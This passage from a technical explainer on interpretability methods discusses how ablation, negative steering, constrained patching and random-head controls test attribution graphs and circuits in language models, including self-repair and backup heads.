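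Optimal ablation makes sense only for a varied set of prompts. If the set contains just the Dallas prompt, the least harmful constant for each part is the value it already has, so every part's measured importance is zero. An attribution graph describes a single prompt, so testing the graph with optimal ablation requires choosing a wider family of prompts first.

Optimal ablation has not become the standard method. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, compared circuits found with different replacement values. Values from counterfactual prompts, which differ from the original in some chosen respect, worked best. On the Mary and John task in GPT-2 Small, one fast search method scored 0.03 with counterfactual values, 0.29 with means and 0.30 with optimal constants. The score measures how far the circuit's behaviour departs from the full model's,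 with 0 being a perfect match. Mueller and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison somewhat favours counterfactuals, because the benchmark also uses them for scoring. They also found full optimal ablation too slow to run on larger models.

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend replacing activations with ones from counterfactual prompts rather than with zeros or means, partly because those activations tend to be closer to ones the model normally produces. But somebody has to write a suitable prompt for each task, and Li and Janson point out that for some behaviours no good one may exist. Mean ablation needs only a collection of prompts, and researchers still use it. Arora and colleagues, for example, test their neuron circuits by setting every neuron outside the circuit to its average.

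### Why zero suits a feature better than a head

Most of the case against zeroing does not apply to a single sparse feature. In the largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku, an average feature is active on about 8 tokens in every million. Its value is already zero on almost all text, so the model was trained mostly on text it processes without that feature.

Zero and mean ablation are nearly the same for a rarely active feature if the mean is taken over ordinary text. A feature that is active on 8 tokens in a million, with an average activation of 4 on those tokens, has a mean of 0.000032. The two methods differ substantially only when the mean is taken over a narrow set of prompts. If the feature's activation at the relevant position is 4 on half of the prompts and 0 on the rest, its mean there is 2. Mean ablation then reduces an activation of 4 to 2, while zero ablation reduces it to 0.

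Zeroing a group of features is riskier because it can create an unusual combination of values, even when each value is common on its own. The model has processed plenty of text with no "Texas" feature active, and plenty of text about Dallas. But it may never have processed text in which the "Dallas" features are strongly active and a dozen "Texas" features that normally accompany them are all at zero. Later layers may then respond to the mismatch as well as to the absence of Texas, which is spoofing in Li and Janson's sense. In the extreme case, zeroing every active feature leaves only the error term and the dictionary's constant vector, which normal text is unlikely to produce.

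Researchers often have to zero features in groups, though, because a supernode may contain many features with small individual effects. In the Gemma-2 2B test, zeroing the five features most strongly associated with induction lowered accuracy on the repeated pattern by only 2.6 percentage points. Zeroing ten lowered it by 4.7 points, and zeroing fifty lowered it by 10.1. Results for several group sizes are more informative than one figure for the whole group, because a sudden jump at some size would be a reason to suspect that the activation had become unnatural.

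Zeroing random groups of fifty features lowered accuracy by less than one point. However, only 100 of the roughly 16,000 features were active on each token, so fifty drawn at random from the whole dictionary would include an average of about 0.3 active ones per token. Zeroing an inactive feature does nothing, so a fair comparison needs random features that are active on the prompt.

### Going below zero

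Anthropic's researchers often go further than zero and use negative steering. In the experiments that Ameisen and colleagues describe, suppressing a supernode usually means setting each of its features to the opposite of its original activation, a strength of −1. This new value replaces the feature's original contribution. Adding −1 times the contribution while leaving the original in place would instead cancel it exactly, which is a zero ablation.

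The researchers push features below zero because setting them to zero often has too little effect to change the model's answer. They suspect that their interventions capture only part of a mechanism even when the graph describes it correctly, and they call their choice of strengths "somewhat ad-hoc and empirically driven". Some of the missing part may be in the error term or in features they left out of the supernode. Another route to the same answer may also compensate for the zeroed features. Pushing a feature below zero counteracts some of what the experiment failed to remove.

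The strength needed varies from one supernode to another. The model continues "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", and the graph for this prompt includes a supernode for saying an acronym with A in the second place. Suppressing that supernode at −1 had only a minor effect on the answer, but a larger effect appeared at −5. Ameisen and colleagues point out that the supernode acts on the answer indirectly and contains a single feature, whereas the one for the letter D contains six.

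However, a result at a strength of −1 or −5 is not a zero-ablation result. Feature activations are never negative in normal use, so the encoder cannot produce these values. The edits are also larger. Zeroing a feature subtracts its contribution once, a strength of −1 subtracts it twice, and −5 subtracts it six times.

The "say Austin" feature from the earlier example shows why one can't just divide by two or six to recover the effect of zeroing. "Texas" had activation 4 and a weight of 0.5 onto "say Austin", and all the other inputs came to 1. If the threshold is 0.5, the four settings give these results:

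| Value of "Texas" | Its input to "say Austin" | Total input | Activation of "say Austin" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (original) | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| −4 (strength −1) | −2 | −1 | 0 |
| −20 (strength −5) | −10 | −9 | 0 |

Zeroing "Texas" lowers "say Austin" by 2 and leaves it active. Both negative settings lower it by 3, which switches it off. Estimating the effect of zeroing as half or a sixth of that fall gives 1.5 or 0.5, not the true value of 2. "Say Austin" can also be active without "Texas", but a reader who saw only the negative results might conclude that it can't.

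In real models, too, the effect of changing a feature is not always proportional to the size of the change. Guo and colleagues added multiples of feature directions to activations and compared the effects with predictions from the model's gradients. The predictions were fairly accurate for changes as large as the feature's highest observed activation. At five times that size, the actual effect differed from the prediction by more than half for most of the features they tested.

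Setting features to large negative values can also make a model give a specific wrong answer, not just weaken the right one. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly completes "36+59=" with 95. When Ameisen and colleagues set the features for the final digit 6 to the negative of their original values, the model confidently answered 98, as one might expect if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. Doing the same to the features for the final digit 9 gave 91, not the 92 one might expect from adding 6 and 6. The researchers warn against reading much into such answers.

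Negative steering can show that a direction influences the answer as the diagram implies. If a feature has no effect at zero and a large one at −5, the model is sensitive to that direction, but the experiment hasn't shown that the feature's actual contribution on the prompt made any difference. Reporting both settings lets readers see which claim the evidence supports.

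## Where to intervene, and which effects the method guarantees

The formula for editing a feature assumed that the feature contributes one vector in one place. A cross-layer transcoder's features, like those in the Dallas graph, contribute a separate vector to the MLP output of their own layer and of every later one. A researcher suppressing "Texas" therefore has to choose which layers to edit. Editing one layer is not enough, because an arrow in the graph sums contributions made in several layers, and the features in one supernode often start in different layers. Subtracting the feature's contribution at every layer as the model runs causes a different problem.

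### Counting an effect twice

To illustrate the problem, Ameisen and colleagues describe a feature in layer 1 that contributes to layers 2, 3 and onward. In the original model, layer 3's output may depend on layer 2's. If it does, a change at layer 2 alters layer 3 before the researcher makes the planned change there.

In this example with invented numbers, the feature accounts for 2 units of layer 2's output, and layer 3 copies whatever layer 2 adds. The transcoder correctly assigns 2 units to each layer, for a total of 4. The researcher tries to zero the feature by subtracting 2 from each layer's output during the run. Layer 2's output falls to 0. Layer 3 now has nothing to copy, so its output is already 0, and subtracting 2 takes it to −2. The total is −2 instead of 0, so the zero ablation has become mild negative steering. The overshoot can become large over many layers.

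### Constrained and iterative patching

Ameisen and colleagues avoid this with constrained patching, which works out all the changes in advance:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the MLP outputs, feature activations and attention patterns.
2. Choose the last layer of the range to be changed, called the intervention layer.
3. For each layer in the range, calculate a new MLP output from the recorded one.
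4. Run the model again with the recorded attention patterns, replacing the MLP outputs in the range with the calculated values.
5. After the intervention layer, let the MLP layers compute as usual.

The calculation in step 3 is the earlier formula with a separate decoder vector for each layer:

new MLP output at layer ℓ = recorded output at layer ℓ + (new value − *a*) × *d* at layer ℓ

In the example, this gives 2 − 2 = 0 at both layers, and the total is 0 as intended.

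If the intervention range stops early, the experiment leaves out the feature's contributions to later layers, unless the model reproduces them itself. If the range runs to the last layer, every MLP output is fixed, so no MLP layer can respond to the change. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this tradeoff makes it hard to measure a feature's entire effect.

Constrained patching also suppresses knock-on effects inside the range. Suppose a researcher changes a feature in layer 1 and the range runs to layer 5. The change may lower a second feature in layer 3, but the researcher calculated the outputs of layers 4 and 5 as if the second feature had stayed the same.

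Iterative patching allows knock-on effects within the patched range. After changing the first feature, the researcher uses the encoders to recompute the features in the next layer, rebuilds the MLP outputs from their new activations, and repeats this through the end of the range. But the transcoder's features, rather than the model's own neurons, then determine the response within the range, so a knock-on effect measured there may exist only in the substitute model. Errors can also build up as the researcher repeatedly encodes and decodes the activations. For these reasons, Ameisen and colleagues prefer constrained patching for testing a graph.

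The software library from Hanna and colleagues uses iterative patching by default, but also offers constrained patching and a version for direct effects. Two researchers could therefore change the same features by the same amount and get different results, so they need to report the method as well as the strength.

### Which effects are evidence

Suppose a graph contains a chain in which feature A excites B, B excites C, and C makes a particular output more likely. A researcher suppresses A, and B, C and the output all fall. The fall in B is very weak evidence for the graph, because the experiment uses the same three things that determine the weight of the arrow from A to B: A's decoder vectors, the frozen attention patterns and B's encoder vector. The effect on B therefore nearly has to agree with the arrow. Ameisen and colleagues write that this effect comes "for free", and that the real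 test is whether C and the output respond as the graph predicts.

The strength of this test depends on where the range ends. In the table, A is in layer 1, B in layer 3 and C in layer 7, and the researcher uses constrained patching with attention frozen.

| Range ends at | Effect on B | Effect on C | Effect on the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 2 | Nearly forced | A real test | A real test |
| Layer 5 | Guaranteed | A weaker test, since only layer 6 can pass on the fall in B | A real test |
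| Layer 8 | Guaranteed | Guaranteed, and limited to A's direct effect | Tests only the layers after 8 |

Lindsey and colleagues describe two ways in which later effects can differ from the graph's predictions. Mechanisms missing from the graph may overwhelm the predicted direct effect, or the predicted indirect effect may not exist in the original model because only the transcoder performed the step from B to C.

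In the Dallas experiment, "Dallas" is A, "Texas" is B and "say Austin" is C. Depending on the layers involved, the method may have guaranteed that "Texas" would fall when the researchers suppressed "Dallas". It may also have guaranteed some of the stability of "say a capital", since a feature with no direct arrow from "Dallas" can't change much before the intervention layer. The model's answers are better evidence. With "Dallas" suppressed, it named other states' capitals, and with "say a capital" suppressed, it gave completions that weren't capitals. Lindsey and colleagues regard effects on the output as the most important validation, because outputs are simple to interpret and these artefacts don't affect them.

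A's decoder vectors may reach C directly, so a fall in C does not by itself show that B carried the effect. Comparing two ranges would help separate the direct and indirect effects. A range that runs up to C's layer leaves only A's direct effect on C. If C falls much further when the range ends before B, features between A and C probably caused the additional fall.

### Choosing the layer after seeing the effect

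In their experiments on the acronym "DAG", Ameisen and colleagues tried different end layers for each supernode and used the one that lowered the answer's logit the most. They say they typically chose layers this way in their case studies, and they give this as one reason their validation is "very coarse".

The acronym graph gives a reason to try several layers. Its "Analytics" features influence the answer mainly through "say _A", "say DA_" and "say DAG" features, which are in layer 13 and beyond. If the intervention range extends past these features, they can't pass the change on. The measured effect should therefore level off before layer 13 and shrink as the range approaches the final layer. A graph could easily fail this prediction about the whole curve. Reporting only the peak, which is the result most favourable to the graph, would leave out most of this test.

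The search also affects the comparison with random features. Suppose suppressing "Analytics" lowers the logit by 1.4 at its best layer, while suppressing a random group lowers it by 0.2 at that layer but by 0.9 at the random group's own best layer. The fair comparison is between 1.4 and 0.9, because each is the largest effect found after trying the same number of layers.

A researcher can choose the range by a rule instead of searching for it. When Hanna and colleagues repeated the Dallas swap on Gemma-2 2B, they constrained the intervention to layers 16 to 21 because they considered this late enough for all the changed features to have an effect. Their "Texas" group contains features from layer 4 to layer 20, so a range ending at layer 10 would have missed some of them.

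### What frozen attention hides

Freezing attention makes direct effects predictable, but it also hides any effect a feature has by changing where the model attends. In the Aunt Sally story, some features direct attention from the second "Aunt" back to "Sally". Suppressing these features can't change that attention while the patterns are frozen, so the experiment could show almost no effect even for features the model's output depends on.

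Multiple-choice questions show the same gap. Claude 3.5 Haiku was asked what year the Second World War ended, with 1776 as option A, 1945 as B and 1865 as C, and it answered B. The attribution graph traced this answer to the letter "B" and to a feature for text following "(b)", but it didn't show how the model knew that 1945 was right. Ameisen and colleagues found three "correct answer" features by hand, and interventions showed that these played a crucial part.

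Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover this step. A head's attention score depends on the vector at the position that is attending, called the query, and the vector at the position it might attend to, called the key. Both vectors are sums of features, so the score can be multiplied out into pairs:

attention score = sum over all pairs of (query feature's activation × key feature's activation × weight of the pair) + terms involving errors and constants

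The model then turns the scores for all positions into an attention pattern, so a high score matters only relative to the others. The decomposition explains the score, but researchers have to inspect manually how it compares with the others.

On the Aunt Sally prompt, features for the name of an aunt or uncle raised the attention score at "Sally". When the researchers steered those features negatively, only where selected heads used them to compute attention, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic aunt names. On the history question, "correct answer" features led heads to attend to option B.

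In a third example, the model was asked whether a banana is yellow. The researchers suppressed a "yellow" feature and added a "red" one in the query input to certain heads. This shifted the heads' attention and changed the answer from yes to no. None of these effects could appear if every attention pattern were frozen.

If attention is left free, as in some swap experiments, a weak result may mean that other heads have compensated for the intervention. Kamath and colleagues had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of heads to change the Aunt Sally answer, but fewer than half as many were enough when they froze the attention patterns of all the other heads. They suspect that when one head stops attending to the name, a later head starts attending to it. A weak result with attention frozen may instead mean that the feature works through attention. Running the experiment both ways helps to distinguish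 these explanations.

Their method also has a drawback. It uses sparse autoencoders on the residual stream instead of transcoders, so the arrows through MLP layers are no longer linear. Work on the problem continues. Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026), in *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, break the space in which queries and keys interact into small interpretable parts. Neuronpedia (2026), a website for exploring features and circuits, has announced a tool from the OpenMOSS group that adds attention to attribution graphs.

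### How well graphs predict interventions

Ameisen and colleagues also checked their graphs more systematically than in the case studies. On 20 prompts, they ablated every feature in the graph and recorded how much each later feature's activation changed. They compared these changes with the influence the graph assigned to each pair of features, including influence through indirect paths. The Spearman correlation, which compares two rankings and equals 1 if they are identical, was 0.72. Few pairs had a large predicted influence and no measured effect, or the reverse.

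For this check, the researchers always used a range from the feature's own layer to two layers later. They call the choice arbitrary, but using the same range every time avoids picking the best layer for each feature. Other aspects of the check make 0.72 look better than it is. Some of the later features fall inside the range, where the method guarantees the direct effects. The comparison also ignores sign, so if the graph shows one feature exciting another, the prediction would count as a success even if the first feature inhibited the second.

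A related check used KL divergence to measure how much ablating each feature changed the model's output. The graph's estimate of a feature's total influence predicted this change better than the feature's direct arrows to the output did, and both predicted it better than the size of the feature's activation. Leaving out the indirect paths therefore made the predictions worse, which gives those paths some support.

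These checks concern the arrows in a graph. The researchers also tested the local replacement model as a whole. They made the same small change in it and in the original model, with attention frozen in both, and compared the effects in later layers. The two models agreed exactly before the change. This comparison measures mechanistic faithfulness, the extent to which a substitute works in the same way as the original.

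One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions, and a normalised squared error of about 0.4. If the error is measured relative to the original model's response, a cosine of 0.8 implies an error of at least 1 − 0.8² = 0.36, even when the substitute's response has the best possible size. Most of the error at this layer therefore comes from the substitute responding in a somewhat wrong direction.

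The mismatch grew considerably over later layers. Larger dictionaries were slightly worse on direction and much worse on size. The researchers suspect the size errors occur because the local replacement model does not recompute the denominators that rescale its vectors. Transcoders trained separately for each layer did about as well on direction. Their error was lower after one layer, but it built up slightly faster in the largest version.

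An arrow between neighbouring layers is therefore fairly trustworthy, though an intervention there tests little. Interventions are most useful for chains that run through many layers, which are much less certain. The successful case studies are consistent with this because they mostly changed whole supernodes and checked whether other groups rose or fell, which is far easier to predict than the response of every feature.

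### How a substitute can learn the wrong mechanism

*A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025), an informal note presented as very preliminary, shows how a transcoder can produce the right output by the wrong mechanism. The original model computes the absolute value of each number in a list separately. A transcoder trained on random inputs learns to do the same. Olah then repeated one input, with 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, so that it made up 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned a new feature that detected this whole input and produced the whole output, because training rewards sparsity and one active feature could now replace three.

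The two mechanisms give the same outputs on the repeated input but respond differently when it changes. If the first number falls from 1 to 0.5, the original model's first three outputs become 0.5, 1 and 1. If the fall halves the activation of the memorised feature, and no other feature compensates, the transcoder's outputs all become 0.5. Olah suggests training transcoders to match both the original model's outputs and how those outputs respond to small changes in the input. In the toy model, this removed the memorised feature, though it left some others slightly distorted.

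*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* (2026) describes a failure more relevant to the Dallas example. The researchers built a two-layer model by hand to compute whether *a* differs from *b* and *c* differs from *d*. The first layer makes the two comparisons and the second combines them. They trained a cross-layer transcoder on this model, and with enough pressure towards sparsity, it reproduced both layers' outputs perfectly without using any second-layer features. Instead, eight first-layer features acted as a lookup table and supplied the final answer directly. Separate transcoders for each layer did recover the second step.

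The full write-up attributes this to how training penalises features. A feature that already contributes to one layer can contribute to others with little added penalty, because the penalty depends on the length of all its decoder vectors concatenated into a single vector. Four decoder vectors of length 1 have a combined length of 2 if they belong to one feature, whereas four separate features with one such vector each would total about 4. Training therefore favours early features that skip intermediate steps.

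The evidence from real language models is less direct. In GPT-2 Small, the cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features in the first layer as in later ones, while jointly trained per-layer transcoders had similar numbers across layers. On Gemma-2 2B, the researchers traced how the model completes a passage of the MIT software licence with "sell". Per-layer transcoders revealed features for lists of present-tense verbs, and setting these to −0.7 times their original activation changed the prediction to "selling". Steering the same features had a similar effect on an invented licence, so they aren't specific to the memorised text. The researchers found no counterpart in the cross-layer graph, which made the completion look like pure memorisation. They accept that nobody knows the true circuit, and that the per-layer transcoders could be adding a step the model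 doesn't use.

This bias removes intermediate steps, so it can't explain why "Texas" appears in the Dallas graph. It matters more when a graph lacks a step, and is a further reason not to conclude that the model skipped it. To check, the write-up recommends blocking the information that passes between two layers of the original model. If the answer depends on an intermediate result, blocking that information should stop the model from giving that answer.

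### The greater-than circuit

According to Neuronpedia, several groups have re-implemented attribution graphs and reproduced many of the original findings. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, chose a task for which a circuit was already known. GPT-2 Small is given "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17" and should continue with a number above 11. Hanna, Liu and Variengien studied this task in 2023 and found MLP neurons that together suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. Dunefsky and colleagues studied the same circuit again in 2024, using per-layer transcoders.

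Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism* used a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features. The researchers built a graph for the 1711 prompt alone, then took the 16 features with the strongest arrows to each of the ten likeliest answers. For about 100 starting years, they calculated how much each feature directly raised or lowered every possible answer:

contribution to an answer = (feature's activation × sum of its decoder vectors) · (output vector for that answer)

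The dot stands for a dot product, which is large when the two vectors point the same way. The most influential features promoted larger numbers, much as in the 2023 study, but the researchers found them without that study's laborious interventions.

Several of the top features, however, depended less on the starting year than the earlier neurons had. One promoted years above 60 almost regardless of the starting year, so it promoted 62 even after 1790. Others were very narrow, including one that contributed only when the starting year was 1711. Some had no obvious connection to the task. One promoted even numbers after odd starting years, another promoted multiples of 5, and a third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires.

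GPT-2 may really use this messier collection of features, or the method may have made the circuit look messier than it is. The researchers chose the features from a graph for 1711, which could explain why one feature responds only to that year. They suggest that combining many prompts might give a cleaner circuit. Their measure also scores each feature alone and counts only its direct contribution to the answer, so it misses any effects through later features.

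Ablations could help show whether GPT-2 relies on the even-number feature to choose a year, but Goodfire ran none. The feature ranked sixth of 146 for the answer 20. If it matters as much as that rank suggests, zeroing it on the 1711 prompt should make odd years more likely and even years less likely. If the probabilities barely change, its high rank is little evidence of how GPT-2 chooses a year.

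## Reading an ablation result: redundancy, compensation and general damage

Suppose Goodfire had zeroed the even-number feature and GPT-2 had produced the same years as before. The feature might still contribute to the answer, because several others may also promote even numbers and any one of them may be enough. Later layers may also have compensated for the loss. A large effect can mislead too, since some parts of a model matter for nearly every task, and removing them spoils the answer whatever role the diagram gives them.

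### Two features worth four logits

In a hypothetical model, features A and B together raise the right answer's logit by 4. A researcher zeroes A alone, B alone, and then both, and records how much the logit falls each time. The results depend on how the features interact.

| Arrangement | Loss from zeroing A | Loss from zeroing B | Loss from zeroing both | Interaction | Regained by restoring A alone |
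|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 4 | +4 | 4 |
| Both are needed | 4 | 4 | 4 | −4 | 0 |
| Effects add | 2 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |

The interaction compares the joint loss with what the separate losses would predict:

interaction = loss from zeroing both − (loss from zeroing A + loss from zeroing B)

A positive interaction means that zeroing both features does more damage than the sum of zeroing each alone, usually because one can make up for the loss of the other. A negative interaction means that zeroing both does less damage than that sum, because the two separate results include some of the same loss. If the Dallas answer needs both "Texas" and "say a capital", their interaction should be negative, since removing either group already does most of the possible damage.

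Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the three arrangements OR, AND and ADDER gates. They show that removing parts from a normal run finds complete AND gates but not complete OR gates. Restoring parts to a corrupted run finds complete OR gates but not complete AND gates, which is consistent with the last column.

If an automated circuit search zeroes A first, performance doesn't drop, so the search discards A. B now matters, so the search keeps it, and the finished circuit works but omits A. Gradient methods that score each part in the intact model can miss both A and B. In the circuits that Chen and colleagues examined, OR gates typically linked backup routes for the same function, while AND gates often joined routes with different functions.

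The interaction also depends on the measure. Suppose the right answer leads its only rival by 4 logits, and zeroing A or B alone reduces that lead by 2 logits while zeroing both reduces it by 4. The interaction in logits is then zero. But the answer's probability falls from 98.2% to 88.1% when either feature is zeroed, and to 50% when both are. The joint loss is 48 percentage points, while the separate losses are about 10 each, so in probability each feature appears to make up for the loss of the other.

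Testing features in pairs can miss redundancy. If any one of three features is enough to produce the behavior, zeroing any two has no effect, and every pairwise interaction is zero. A supernode of 12 features has 66 pairs but 4,083 groups of two or more.

### Self-repair

Later parts of a model can also change what they contribute when an earlier part is removed, which reduces the damage. Researchers call this self-repair. They first saw it in the GPT-2 Small circuit for choosing between Mary and John, where other heads took over copying the right name after the heads that normally copy it were removed.

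In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied compensation in Chinchilla 7B using 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about which sport Honus Wagner played. For each layer, they measured the direct effect, which is what the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit. They then replaced that output with the layer's outputs on other prompts, recomputed the later layers, and measured the total effect, which is the resulting change in the answer's logit.

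For most prompts and layers, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect, although we might expect it to be at least as large because later layers also lose an input. After the researchers removed an attention layer, a later attention layer often contributed more to the answer. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely answer, also lowered it less. These responses were strongest in the middle layers, where they restored about 70% of the lost logit.

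Chinchilla 7B compensates for ablated parts even though it was trained without dropout, a technique that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Dropout was an earlier explanation for such compensation, since it might teach a network to cope with missing parts. McGrath and colleagues warn that a small ablation effect doesn't show that a part is unimportant.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, tested single attention heads on ordinary text, in several families of models. They define self-repair as a difference:

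self-repair = change in the answer's logit − change in the head's direct effect

Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the answer's logit, and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2. The self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. A researcher who looked only at the ablation would estimate the head's contribution at less than half its direct effect.

Self-repair is too erratic to correct for by scaling up every ablation result. Rushing and Nanda found that it varied widely between heads, and between tokens for the same head. Sometimes it exceeded the head's direct effect, so removing a helpful head made the right answer more likely. They are less worried about circuit discovery, which only has to separate important parts from unimportant ones. A few parts matter far more than the rest, so they usually still stand out, but borderline parts may be misclassified.

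Some self-repair happens because the model rescales its vectors. Suppose a head contributes 1 to a logit, everything else contributes 9, and the model divides the total by 1. Removing the head shortens the vector, so the divisor might fall to 0.95. The logit is then 9 ÷ 0.95, or about 9.5, so the loss is about half what we would expect, even though no other part of the model has changed its output. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling makes up for around 30% of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat this as a rough figure. Freezing the divisor at its original value removes this source of repair.

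### Backups and counterweights

Compensation can also come from a later component that was already partly cancelling the one removed. In Rushing and Nanda's example, an early component adds *x* to a logit and a later one subtracts 0.7*x* in response. Removing the first also stops the second from subtracting, so the logit falls by only 0.3*x*. They traced much of this effect in MLP layers to small sets of neurons, which differed from prompt to prompt.

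In *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue that such opposition explains self-repair more generally. They call the opposing parts counterweights. They tested four models that judged whether statements were true. Each true statement had a false twin that differed in one detail. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for slightly more than half of the verdict. The researchers varied these neurons between their value on a statement and their value on its twin, and measured what later parts of the model contributed to the verdict at each setting.

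A backup that switches on should contribute the same amount until the signal falls far enough, and then rise. The later parts followed a roughly straight line instead:

contribution = own part + slope × dose

A dose of 1 is the neuron's original value, −1 is its value on the twin, and 0 is halfway between them. Suppose a later component contributes 0.2 − 0.8 × dose to the answer. Its contribution is −0.6 at dose 1, 0.2 at dose 0 and 1.0 at dose −1. A researcher who compares only doses 1 and 0 would see the component switch from opposing the answer to supporting it, and might call it a backup, even though it follows the same linear rule at every dose.

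Of the 81 later parts tested, 68 had slopes reliably different from zero, and 52 of these were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two further doses, with a median error of 9% of each part's range. This is fairly good evidence for a gradual response, although Ahmad and colleagues accept that another smooth curve might fit too. They studied one main task and picked later parts that promote or suppress words about truth, so we can't use 52 out of 81 to estimate how common counterweights are.

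The dose scale also shows how far an ablation moves an activation. If a neuron's activation is 5 on a true statement and 3 on its false twin, zeroing it gives a dose of −4, far beyond the twin's value. If a sparse feature is 4 on the Dallas prompt and 0 on the Oakland prompt, zeroing it gives a dose of only −1. Setting the feature to −4, as in negative steering at strength −1, gives a dose of −3. This stronger intervention may therefore cause more compensation as well as more damage, though the straight-line rule held only between 1 and −1.

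Compensation can hide much of a part's importance. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) returns to the Mary and John task. Removing the three main heads that copy the right name reduced its lead over the wrong one only from 2.57 logits to 2.29, while eight documented backup heads roughly tripled their combined direct contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their original outputs while removing the main heads reduced the lead by a further 0.57. Removing both sets did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects, a positive interaction.

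These backups already contributed something before the ablation, which fits a gradual response better than a switch. In the same GPT-2 circuit, Ahmad and colleagues found that seven of the ten heads their intervention could reach followed the straight-line rule, all with negative slopes. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports that removing ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one at a time steadily increased the backup response, while heads that suppress copied words almost stopped suppressing them. Cutting only the direct connection to the backup heads did not produce their usual response, so they probably also respond to changes that pass through other parts of the model.

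Later layers can counteract earlier ones even when nothing is ablated. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) found that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer added. Changing the strength of one layer's contribution changed how strongly the next layer counteracted it. This could make the effects of ablations look weak, but it can't fully explain self-repair, because GPT-2 shows self-repair without this pattern.

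### Finding the parts that compensate

Gong and colleagues avoid testing every combination by treating the removed heads as one group and asking which other heads matter more afterwards. In terms of losses, this is the same interaction as in the toy case:

interaction of a head with the group = loss from removing the head after the group − loss from removing the head alone

The score measures how much the model's output probabilities change, so the researcher doesn't have to specify a right and a wrong answer. It ranked a documented backup head above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model.

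The researchers also removed other groups of three heads, chosen to match the real group in depth and in how much their removal disturbed the task and the output. The score then ranked a documented backup above another head only 40% of the time, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore respond to the loss of these particular heads rather than to damage in general.

Gong and colleagues also prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant part in the intact model, with the same activation, gradient and single-ablation effect. This is a particular problem for attribution graphs, because a backup feature that is inactive on the prompt does not appear in them.

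Most of the evidence for self-repair concerns layers, heads and neurons, and McGrath and colleagues listed self-repair in features as an open question. The method of intervention also matters, because constrained patching prevents the MLP layers inside its range from compensating. If ablating a "Texas" supernode has a large effect with a long range and a small one with a short range, the layers that only the long range covers may be compensating in the short-range test. But the long range also removes more of the features' own contributions, which could also explain the difference.

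### When a large effect is general damage

A researcher who sees a large effect needs to check whether removing other parts would have done the same. In *Skill Path*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in GPT-2 Small. They looked for chains of components behind three skills, including induction. Removing the 325 to 622 chains for a skill stopped the model from giving its original next token on almost all samples. Removing 50 or 500 random chains had a much smaller effect. The set of 500 is the fairer comparison because it is close in size to the sets of skill chains.

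Xu (2026), in *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure*, ran a similar test across several models and found that many plausible circuits did not clearly pass. The study used three models with about a billion active parameters each: Pythia 1B, OLMo 1B and OLMoE 1B-7B. OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token. All three did four tasks:

- Choose the right name, as in the Mary and John task.
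- Give a year later than the starting year, as in the greater-than task.
- Continue a sequence such as the days of the week.
- Recall which of two people lives in which city.

For each task, Xu picked heads whose attention pattern suggested the expected role, such as attending to the right name at the end of the prompt. Xu removed the picked heads as a group by mean ablation, usually five at a time. For the control, Xu removed the same number of other heads, chosen from the same layers in ten random draws. The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the average and standard deviation of the random draws in brackets.

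| Heads removed | Pythia 1B | OLMo 1B | OLMoE 1B-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attend to the right name | +7 (+2.7 ± 4.0) | −17 (−9.6 ± 8.8) | −18 (−0.5 ± 5.1) |
| Attend to the repeated, wrong name | −33 (−4.4 ± 7.3) | −32 (−6.6 ± 9.3) | +1 (−10.6 ± 13.5) |
| Attend to the starting year | −69 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −1 (0.0 ± 0.0) | −5 (0.0 ± 0.1) |
| Attend to the latest item in a sequence | −38 (−21.0 ± 29.5) | −81 (−57.5 ± 18.1) | −2 (−21.3 ± 31.7) |

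Ablating the starting-year heads in Pythia, the right-name heads in OLMoE, or the wrong-name heads in either Pythia or OLMo clearly did more damage than ablating random heads. Ablating OLMoE's starting-year heads also did more damage, but the effect was small.

The sequence heads in OLMo show why the control matters. Removing them caused a fall of 81 points, which is not decisive because removing random heads caused a fall of 57.5. All five picked heads were in the first layer, which does basic processing of the input, and removing almost any five heads there is destructive. In Pythia, removing one random set of heads caused a fall of 73 points, nearly twice the fall from removing the heads picked for the task.

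Xu summarises these comparisons as ratios, which can mislead when the random effect is close to zero. The ratio is 34 for OLMoE's right-name heads and only 7.4 for Pythia's wrong-name heads, but the two effects are similar when measured in standard deviations from the random average, at 3.4 and 3.9. With only ten random groups, a test based on rank alone also can't give a p-value below 1/11, or about 9%, even if the picked heads do more damage than every random group.

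### Small effects on accuracy, and improvements

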